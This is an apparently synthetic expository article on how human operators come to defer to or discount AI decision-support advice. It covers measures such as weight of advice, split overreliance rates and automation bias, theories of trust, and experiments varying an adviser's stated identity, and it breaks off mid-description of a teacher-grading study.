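# How human operators gain and lose deference toward AI decision-support systems

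## What deference to a decision-support system is, and how it is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives advice on a case to a person, called the operator, who then makes or signs the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to find tumours on scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to choose which reports to investigate. Operators sometimes give up a correct judgement for the system's wrong one, and sometimes dismiss advice that would have prevented a mistake. Psychologists, engineers and medical researchers have studied both failures for decades, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

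*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a hospital radiologist, Dr. D, estimating a boy's bone age. Bone age is how mature the skeleton looks on an x-ray of the hand, and it helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth with hormones. Dr. D compared the x-ray with the standard images in a textbook and estimated a bone age between 8 and 9. Then she looked at the department's AI estimate, which was between 9 and 10, closer to 10. She checked the x-ray and textbook again, found nothing new in either, decided that the AI was overestimating, and kept her estimate.

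### Deference, reliance and trust

Dr. D did not defer. Deference means adopting an adviser's judgement in place of one's own, or over it, because of who or what gave it. If she had written down 10 because she thought the tool was better than she was at this kind of task, that would have been deference. If she had instead re-examined the image after seeing the tool's answer, noticed a bone she had misjudged, and then moved to 10, she would have reached the same number because of the evidence. Someone who saw only the two numbers could not distinguish these cases. He could record reliance, which is the observable behaviour of following advice, whatever the reason. Trust is the attitude or expectation that an adviser will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

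The three do not always occur together in practice. Dr. D's department had welcomed its tool, and published studies reported that the tool matched radiologists' "normal" or "abnormal" verdicts in over 95% of test cases, yet the department's radiologists rarely let it change a reading. A chest radiologist in the same hospital asked how anyone could trust the machine that much, yet her department regularly revised its lung readings after examining what a different AI tool had marked. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can also follow advice they distrust because they have little choice. Dr. D could have thought the tool was wrong and signed its number anyway to get through the queue.

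*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) found a gap of this kind among 138 radiologists, who were shown chest x-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but some radiologists were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced colleague. Those who saw the AI label rated the advice as poorer. The label made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong, so both groups had apparently relied on it about equally. The ratings also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a similar experiment that used only correct advice, physicians rated the AI-labelled advice higher than the human-labelled advice.

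Few studies try to separate deference from reliance on evidence. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* by asking radiology residents why they changed their assessments. Ten residents made 2,230 readings of mammograms on a five-step scale of suspicion, then reassessed them four weeks later with an AI system's output in view. They changed the category in 216 readings. The residents said that the AI had pointed out an overlooked finding in 79 of these, that they trusted the AI over their first judgement in 70, and that the reason was something else or unclear in 67. Only the 70, about a third, are plainly deference. In another 325 readings, the residents kept the category and changed only their stated confidence, and for 271 of those they gave trust in the AI as the reason. A count of changed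 diagnoses would miss all of these. The split is rough because the residents chose from only three reasons and nobody reread the images without AI for comparison. Some of the changes may owe more to a second look than to the AI.

### The judge-adviser design

Most experiments measure only influence, which requires knowing what the person thought beforehand. In the judge-adviser design, a person answers a question, sees advice, and may then revise the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that researchers built the design to study advice between people, long before reliance on AI was a field. Dr. D's routine followed the same order, since she formed her own opinion before she considered the tool's advice.

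When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of a possible 40, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. If we take Dr. D's first reading as 8.5 and the tool's as 9.9, her weight of advice was 0. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) followed the common practice of setting these values to 1 and 0, respectively. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the measure excludes cases of initial agreement.

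The weight measures how far a person moves toward the advice, not whether moving improved the answer. If the true value in the example is 140, the person has halved the error. If it is 110, the error is the same size as before, 10 too high instead of 10 too low. If it is 100, the person has moved away from a correct answer. A person who gets advice from a single randomly chosen peer should generally average the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. According to the studies that Logg and colleagues cite, people move only 30 to 35% of the way. Since people underuse advice from other people too, a low weight on a machine's advice is not by itself a sign that they distrust machines.

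### Counting yes-or-no decisions

A biopsy decision is yes or no, so researchers count cases instead of measuring how far the operator moves toward the advice. They can count how often the operator changes the first answer to match the advice (switching) or how often the final answer matches the advice (agreement). Agreement is easy to collect, but it is also easily misinterpreted.

Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. An operator accepts 90% of the right advice (72 cases) and 60% of the wrong advice (12 cases), so total agreement is 84%. The operator has accepted 12 wrong answers and rejected 8 right ones, even though 84% agreement looks healthy for a system that is right 80% of the time. Two other operators could reach the same 84% by accepting very different mixes of right and wrong advice.

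| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as above | 72 | 12 | 84% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 84% | 96 |
| C | 64 | 20 | 84% | 64 |

Operator A is exactly as accurate as the system alone. Operator B catches most of the system's errors, while Operator C catches none and rejects a fifth of its correct advice. Careful studies therefore report agreement with correct advice separately from agreement with wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

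Even the split figures can mislead if a study doesn't record what the operator answered before seeing the advice. A might have got some of the 12 harmful agreements wrong unaided, so the advice changed nothing in those cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore scores only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. It looks at whether operators keep a right answer when the system is wrong and switch from a wrong one when the system is right. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. Most of the rest counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of overreliance for the same behaviour.

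Counting how often people change their answers after seeing a system's advice is more informative when the changes are sorted by whether they were correct. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 brain-scan cases with support from the language model DeepSeek-R1, improving it in 104 cases and worsening it in 24. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, give an example where sorting by correctness changes the conclusion. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice, and showed some of them the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When those two conclusions visibly agreed, people followed the overall advice more often but got no better at spotting bad advice. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was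 right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

### When deferring is a mistake

Deference is not by definition an error. Whether an operator defers too much depends on how accurate the system and the operator each are, and on whether the operator can tell good advice from bad.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put this into a formula and fitted it to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake videos. When the system disagreed with a person and was right, people took its advice in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%, which means that they gave way in 20%. Write H for the operator's accuracy alone, A for the adviser's, t for the share of right opposing advice that the operator takes, and w for the share of wrong opposing advice. If operator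 and adviser err independently, and nobody changes an answer that the adviser shares, then:

accuracy with advice = H·A + H·(1 − A)·(1 − w) + (1 − H)·A·t

The formula's terms cover the cases where both are right, where the operator rightly holds firm, and where the operator accepts a correction. One of the ten datasets asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People alone were right 51% of the time and the system 87%. With the average rates of 34% and 20%, the formula gives about 64%, which is better than working alone but far below the 87% people would have scored by always accepting the system's answer. If the operator were right 87% of the time and the system 51%, the same rates would bring the operator down to about 81%. The same readiness to yield is therefore too low for the first case and too high for the second.

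If an operator cannot tell right advice from wrong and defers at a single rate r, the formula for accuracy simplifies to H + r·(A − H). More deference then raises accuracy if the adviser is better than the operator and lowers it if the adviser is worse. Only an operator with some ability to tell right advice from wrong has reason to defer selectively. Berger and colleagues found that people in their datasets were poor at telling the two apart and also took too little advice overall, given that the systems were more accurate on average.

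### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while neglecting contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Acting on a wrong recommendation is called an error of commission, and missing a problem the system did not flag is called an error of omission. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, traces the concept to studies in aviation and healthcare.

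Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured errors of both omission and commission. They had 120 medical students prescribe for nine patients in a simulated system, where each list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for that patient. The students had a drug reference and were warned that alerts were occasionally incorrect. They missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. In the remaining scenarios, the system gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false one for a safe medicine. Students then missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of scenarios (omission) and left out the safe one in 64% (commission), compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The 49% missed without alerts suggests that students would have made well over half of the omission errors anyway.

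Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe how people treat advice from an algorithm compared with advice from another person. Algorithm aversion means using an algorithm's advice less than equally good or worse human advice. In the experiments that named the effect, it appeared especially after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person.

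The belief that people resist such advice goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts of a case using judgement, and in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines them. Meehl argued that the formulas did better. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) cites a later meta-analysis of 136 studies that put the average advantage of algorithms at 10%. Clinical psychologists met Meehl's claim with what Daniel Kahneman later called "hostility and disbelief". Logg and colleagues observe that such anecdotes became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. The anecdotes also concern experts who were hearing that a formula could beat their own judgement, which is a poor test of how they would weigh a formula's advice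 against another adviser's.

### The need for a human adviser

A person who overrules an algorithm may distrust algorithms, or may simply be overconfident in their own opinion. People also discount advice from other people, so overruling an algorithm doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, a study needs a second group of participants who get their advice from a human.

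The AI and the human adviser must also give the same advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final call on mammograms after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. Final accuracy was 80.8% after the AI readings and 85.0% after the human ones, but the AI's own readings were also less accurate (74.0% versus 84.5%), so worse advice could explain the entire gap. Experimenters remove this possibility by keeping the advice the same and changing its stated source. Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the figure of 163 pounds, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Bogert and colleagues did the same with the number of people in a crowd, attributing the figure either to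 an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to 5,000 other people.

Even when the advice is identical, whether people prefer to take it from a machine or a human depends on who the human is. The human is a crowd of thousands in one experiment, one anonymous participant in another and an experienced radiologist in a third, and people reasonably give these different weight.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how operators treat machine advice, and each is good for something different:

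- Theories predict when people should favour a machine or hold its mistakes against it. They cannot show that anyone does so, but they indicate which experiments would tell rival explanations apart.
- Experiments that vary only the adviser's stated identity, status or accuracy can show that the description itself caused a change. Their participants are mostly lay people: in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.
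- Experiments in which the adviser makes mistakes can trace how reliance falls after an error, and whether it recovers.
- Experiments on out-groups, social categories to which a person feels he or she does not belong, can test whether people treat an AI as an outsider and discount it for that reason.
- Simulated clinical cases put trained professionals in front of problems with a known answer. No patient suffers if they are careless, and they know it.
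- Records from working systems can count overrides, the recorded decisions to go against a recommendation or alert, in large numbers and with real consequences. They often lack the operator's first opinion, so it is hard to say what the advice changed.
- Fieldwork can supply the reasons. Lebovitz and colleagues heard Dr. D think aloud, which no log would have captured. They could not establish whether the hospital's breast radiologists, who mostly ignored their own AI tool, were right to do so, because full follow-up on the patients' health did not exist.

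## Theories of why people treat machine advice differently from human advice

There are five theories of why an operator might treat advice from a machine differently from the same advice from a person. They overlap, and more than one may be true of the same operator. But they make different predictions about how much deference will fall when the adviser makes a mistake, and whether the operator will also defer less to other machines, so experiments can test them against each other.

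### Trust calibration

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, start from a theory that operators rely on whichever they think is more reliable, the machine or themselves. This theory gives machines no special status.

John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust and self-confidence in the early 1990s with a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days, and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). One subsystem failed from time to time. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reports that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to run the plant by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. Self-confidence matters in driving too. When a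 car navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much an operator's trust varies with the machine's capability, so trusting a 60% accurate system nearly as much as a 95% accurate one shows poor resolution. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right function at the right time, as when a radiologist trusts a tool on lungs but not on bones.

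*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) criticises the usual practice of measuring trust once, because two operators with the same score may be moving in opposite directions. Lee and Moray modelled the movement with a first-order differential equation. A minimal version is:

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

Here T is trust, C is the capability that the operator currently observes, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest just after a change in performance and closes about 63% of the gap between T and C in one time constant. Lee and Moray's model accounted for 60 to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. Operators changed their behaviour less readily than a smooth curve suggests. Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants rarely reassigned a subsystem within a session, even after it had failed.

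Whether trust recovers depends on whether the operator keeps seeing how the automation performs. Someone who switches a pump to manual control no longer sees how well the automatic controller would have run it, and so gets no new evidence for trusting it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust did not fully recover when the automation improved. Trust should recover more easily with a decision-support system that displays its advice on every case, because a sceptical radiologist can still see its answers while ignoring them.

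The calibration theory implies that an operator who thinks a machine and a colleague equally reliable will rely on them equally. It also implies that people will use a machine once they learn that it is better than they are, but Dzindolet and colleagues found that many did not. They showed students 200 slides of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each answer, the students saw the verdict of an automated "contrast detector". At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, with a 50-cent coupon for each correct answer in ten random trials. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which fits the theory if they disbelieved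 or discounted the feedback. Others felt obliged to be paid for their own work, a motive the theory does not account for.

Another group saw the detector's verdict before answering and erred in the opposite direction. They were wrong on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. This pattern was the same whether the detector was 60, 75 or 90% accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, arguing that people who get the advice first use it as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. That may be so, but the experiments also differed in what they measured, since one recorded an answer for each slide and the other a single choice about payment.

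### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is a hypothesis about where an operator's first estimate of a machine's reliability comes from, which calibration does not explain. According to the hypothesis, people who have no experience with a system have only a general idea of machines to go on, and they think of machines as nearly perfect.

Dzindolet and colleagues directly measured how many errors people expect from machine and human advisers. They told some students that they would get advice on the 200 slides from the contrast detector, and others that it would come from a previous participant. Both groups heard that their adviser was not perfect. On average, the students expected 14 errors from the machine and 46 from the person, or 93% accuracy compared with 77%.

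Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, considers Madhavan and Wiegmann's *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007) the fullest account of the schema. People expect machines to be rigid, reliable and consistent, and expect other people to be adaptable but prone to error. Deference to a machine should therefore start higher than deference to a person, and fall further after a mistake, because the mistake contradicts what the operator believed about the machine. Prahl connects this with expectancy violations theory, which holds that an event affects our opinion of someone more when it breaks an expectation than when it confirms one. Researchers first developed the theory to explain reactions to surprising behaviour, such as a stranger standing too close.

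The schema depends on people expecting more of machines than of humans to begin with. Prahl's review finds that people usually relied more on automated advice than on human advice at first, especially when the experimenter described both advisers as experts. In the few studies that found initial mistrust of the machine, participants knew nothing about either adviser's expertise. The high expectation may therefore depend on how the machine is introduced. It may also depend on the period, because most of these studies predate chatbots, whose mistakes are familiar to many users.

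A more demanding test is to warn people of the machine's true error rate. If deference falls because errors are surprising, it should fall less among people who believe the warning.

### Whether a steeper fall is irrational

Researchers often present the harsher reaction to a machine's error as a bias. It need not be one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an adviser is sound with probability 95% and otherwise faulty, and a faulty adviser errs 30% of the time. You believe that a sound machine errs 1% of the time and a sound human 10%. The adviser then makes one mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is faulty becomes:

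- machine: (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0150 / 0.0245 ≈ 61%
- human: (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.0150 / 0.1100 ≈ 14%

Under these beliefs, a sound machine almost never errs, so a machine that makes an error is probably faulty. Sound human advisers err often enough that a single mistake is only weak evidence against one. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

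| Illustration | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being faulty, at the start | 5% | 5% |
| After one error | 61% | 14% |
| After two errors | 98% | 32% |
| Expected error rate on the next case, at the start | 2.5% | 11% |
| Expected error rate after one error | 19% | 13% |
| Correct answers needed after one error to return to 5% | 10 | 5 |

After one mistake each, the machine goes from being a much better adviser than the human to a worse one, so a perfectly rational person would switch to the human. If both advisers then gave four correct answers in a row, the machine would again have the lower expected error rate, and that person would switch back. The example therefore doesn't justify refusing to return to the machine after seeing it give a long run of good advice, though people who stop looking at its advice never see such a run.

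The example also shows how Bayesian updating differs from one version of expectancy violations theory. Prahl cites research in which a first bad surprise mainly made people uncertain, and a second confirmed their low opinion and changed their behaviour. In the table, however, the first error causes most of the drop in trust in the machine.

The asymmetry here comes entirely from the prior beliefs, so their accuracy matters. If sound machines actually err 10% of the time, one mistake should raise the probability of a fault to 14%, and anyone who goes to 61% has reasoned correctly from a false belief. The students' expectations about the slides give less extreme numbers. If sound advisers err as often as the students forecast (7% for the machine and 23% for the person) and a faulty adviser is right only half the time, one error raises the probability of a fault to 27% for the machine and 10%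 for the person. But none of the three contrast detectors in the companion experiment reached 93% accuracy, so a belief that machines in general do this well would have been too generous.

An operator who learns that the machine errs more often than expected will forgive its errors more readily, but the drawback is that the operator should also defer to it less from the start.

### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

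In the calculation, neither adviser learns from the mistake, but people may assume that a person will learn and a machine will not. This belief resembles the other half of the schema, that machines are rigid and people are adaptable, but it does not require people to expect machines to be perfect.

Forgiving a person's mistake but not a machine's can be sensible when only the person will learn from it. Suppose a junior doctor and a machine both misread one recurring type of case, which makes up 5% of the work, and a supervisor points out the first mistake to each. Their records are identical, but if only the doctor stops making the mistake, the machine's future error rate will be five percentage points higher.

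The belief that machines repeat their mistakes is true of some systems but not others. A program whose settings stay fixed after release will repeat its mistake on the same input until someone updates it. Developers may regularly retrain another system on its corrected errors. An operator who assumes that every system is fixed will judge the others too harshly.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists several causes of aversion, including a desire to stay in control, a belief that human experts know things no algorithm could, and "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. Both the schema and the learning belief could explain asymmetrical forgiveness, but they predict different responses to a warning that the machine errs in one case out of ten. If the schema is the cause, deference should fall less after an error,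 because the operator expected mistakes. The warning gives no reason to think the machine will improve, so it should not help operators who doubt that the machine can learn. Evidence that the system has improved since its last errors should restore deference if those doubts were the problem. Experiments have since tested both beliefs.

### Computers as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people respond to computers socially, applying rules they learned with other people even though they know machines have no feelings. Lee and See give examples from this research. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, and software that made tentative suggestions appealed more to submissive ones, much as people prefer others with a similar personality. People also rated the content on a television set more highly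 when they thought the set was a specialist that showed only news.

If this theory is right, most findings about human advisers should also apply to machines. A confident manner or an expert title should raise deference to a machine about as much as to a person, and an apology after a mistake should help both. A steep fall in deference that happens only with machines would be unlikely. It would count against the theory if people gave different weight to the same advice, given in the same manner by an adviser of the same standing, just because they thought a machine had produced it.

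An experiment that Lee and See describe partly supports the social account. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. When its performance declined, trust dropped quickly in both groups, as the social account predicts. But trust was more closely related to delegation when participants thought the partner was a machine. Those who thought the partner was human also delegated more if they believed that others found them untrustworthy. One possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine.

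The coupon experiments suggest a similar limit. In one, 24 of 55 students with a human aid said they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, compared with 9 of 54 with an automated aid. Taking payment for a machine's answers mostly did not seem unfair to students in the way that taking it for another student's answers did. People may apply some social rules to machines, such as those about manner and expertise, but not rules about what they owe each other.

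### Machines as an out-group

Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people divide others into their own group and out-groups, and favour their own. Tajfel divided schoolboys on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and found that they still awarded more money to members of their own group. People also tend to see members of an out-group as more alike than they are. Applied to advice, the theory implies that operators will place machines in an out-group, assume that machines are much alike, and credit them with less goodwill than they would a colleague.

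People may distrust a machine's advice even when they don't doubt its competence. A nurse may accept that a triage program is accurate and still suspect that it was designed to save the hospital money. As Lee and See note, a program has no intentions of its own, but it reflects those of its designers. People who distrust the machine may therefore distrust whoever built or bought it, and researchers would have to rule that out before attributing the distrust to group membership.

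The most distinctive prediction is that if people see machines as interchangeable, one system's failure should reduce their trust in all of them. Researchers call it algorithmic transference when people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they would from one person's failure to other people. Some generalising is reasonable, since two copies of the same program share every fault and two programs trained on the same data may share many. Generalising to an unrelated system from another maker is harder to justify.

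Early evidence from process control goes against the idea that distrust of one machine spreads widely to others. When one automatic controller failed in the simulated plants, operators' trust in similar but independent controllers did not decline, according to Lee and See. But those operators could watch each controller separately and had reason to learn which was faulty. People probably judge a system by its category when they know little about the system itself. Lee and See describe a similar pattern in trust between people, in which we trust an engineer we have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role, and such trust can collapse when events violate our expectations.

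To test whether people discount an AI's advice because they see the AI as an out-group member, researchers need to compare it with advice from a human outsider as well as a colleague. If people discount the AI and a human from a rival group equally, group membership could explain the discount. If they discount the AI more, something about machines must be adding to the effect. Experiments on AI as an out-group member use such comparisons.

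### Where the predictions differ

None of the theories was designed to cover every stage of a relationship with an adviser, so several entries below extend a theory's mechanism beyond its original use. The theories also explain little about which tasks people think suit a machine, which is the subject of the capability–personalization framework. Each entry compares a machine with a human adviser who gives the same advice.

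| Theory | Initial deference | Fall after an error | Spread to other systems | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration | Equal if the two seem equally reliable | Follows the drop in perceived reliability | Little, if the operator can tell which system failed | Gradual; incomplete if the operator stops watching |
| Perfect automation schema | Higher for the machine | Steeper, unless the operator expected errors | Some, if the error discredits machines in general | Partial; the belief in perfection does not return |
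| Belief that algorithms cannot learn | No clear difference | Steeper, even if the operator expected errors | To systems that seem equally fixed | Slow, unless the system visibly improves |
| Computers as social actors | Similar, given the same manner and status | Similar | No more than between people | Similar; an apology should help |
| Social identity | Lower than for a colleague, similar to a human outsider | Steeper than for a colleague | Wide, because machines seem alike | Slow, unless the operator comes to see the machine as part of the team |

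## Experiments that vary the stated identity, status and accuracy of the adviser

An operator who has never used a system can judge it only by its description, so researchers vary the description alone. On tasks with a right answer, people in these experiments usually followed an algorithm at least as readily as they followed other people. The preference is modest and depends on the task and on who the human adviser is. In one large experiment with professionals, it also depended on whether the adviser's mistake was harsh or generous.

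### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues, whose experiments gave algorithm appreciation its name, wanted advice that they could honestly attribute either to people or to an algorithm. They used the average of many people's estimates, since averaging is a simple algorithm. Some participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, while others forecast where songs would place on the next Billboard chart or predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date.

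| Task | Participants | Human adviser as described | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Participants in an earlier study | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 other people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
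| Another visual estimate | 671 | One person chosen at random from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight every time, even when judging romantic attraction, where one might expect people to trust human intuition. Before publishing, Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, with a cash prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 12 points less.

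The last row of the table shows that people can prefer an algorithm and still underuse it. In that experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's figure drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from just one of them. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = variance of own error / (variance of own error + variance of adviser's error)

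For an adviser as accurate as oneself, this gives the usual weight of 0.5. The average of 314 such people's estimates has 1/314 of the error variance, so its weight should be 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the human adviser 0.26 too little weight and the algorithm 0.66 too little.

People also chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgement. In another experiment, 403 participants had to estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, and first chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The 88% may overstate people's preference for the algorithm, since the instructions described it as a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts" and included no such praise for the other participant.

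### Forecasting professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The lay people gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. With human advice, the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice, the professionals did worse than the lay people.

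The professionals resisted advice in general, although researchers often cite this result as evidence that experts resist algorithms. The professionals also differed from the lay sample in more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the lay sample, and they were seven years older on average.

The evidence that ignoring the advice reduced accuracy comes from only three events. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to "it happens" and "it does not happen", so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain. On the sanctions, it put the chance at 12%, and the event happened two days before the deadline, so it scored 1.55. The advice therefore averaged about 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering 50%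 to all three questions. The professionals who ignored this advice were less accurate than lay people who used it, but a different result on one question could have changed the gap considerably.

### Harder tasks

Bogert and colleagues used their crowd-counting task to test whether people rely more on an algorithm when a task is difficult. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,500 participants in total, using both easy and hard photographs.

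In the first experiment, each participant saw only one label, algorithm or crowd, and the advice was always correct. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 11 percentage points for easy photographs and by a further 3.6 for hard ones. In the second experiment, every participant saw both labels. The algorithm label's advantage on easy photographs shrank to under 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while hard photographs again added about 4 points. The extra reliance on algorithms for hard photographs was small and almost identical in all three experiments. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

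In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. Nobody told them which figures were wrong, so they must have judged the bad ones implausible by looking at the photograph. People can therefore discount implausible advice slightly more when it comes from an algorithm than from a crowd, even before they have confirmed that it is wrong.

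### Whether people move, and how far

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way to the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, separated the two possibilities with their activation–integration model, in which a person first decides whether to heed the advice (activation) and then how far to move (integration).

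Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 people online for a series of experiments. In the main ones, participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a street photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person described by a few census facts earned at least $50,000. They answered by placing a slider between two options, saw advice with an icon of a person or a computer, and could then move the slider. The advice was the same under both icons. The researchers counted a participant as activated if the participant moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

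| Task | Expected to do better | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

About six percentage points more answers moved under one label than under the other, and the direction matched what participants believed about the task. Among people who had changed which option they favoured, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in how people used the advice. If, for example, people who move go 70% of the way to the advice, the average weight for the paintings would be about 0.32 with the human label and 0.37 with the AI label. That gap would come from about six more answers in every hundred changing, with most people behaving exactly as they would have with a human adviser, but it could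 be misread as everyone trusting the AI a little more.

Participants' beliefs about who was better at the task predicted whether they heeded the advice. Beliefs in the assigned adviser that were one standard deviation stronger were associated with about 28% higher odds of moving toward the advice, but had no detectable effect on how far participants moved. The result was similar in Britain, but weaker and not statistically reliable in a sample from Asia. Thirty-seven dermatologists who judged skin lesions changed about 30% of their answers, whichever label the adviser was given.

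Later work has not fully supported the division into two stages. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) applied the same model to people trying to detect AI-written text, correcting statistically for the non-random selection of those who move. The adviser's identity affected both whether people moved toward the advice and how far. When the advice was far from a person's first answer, the person was more likely to move but covered a smaller share of the distance. The model is still useful for describing behaviour, but whether a label affects only the first stage seems to depend on the task or the method.

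### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The participants so far have mostly been lay people receiving fairly good advice, but a human overseer's job is to catch bad advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment that gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece advice that was always wrong.

Each teacher saw one student's work in their own subject, with a checklist that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

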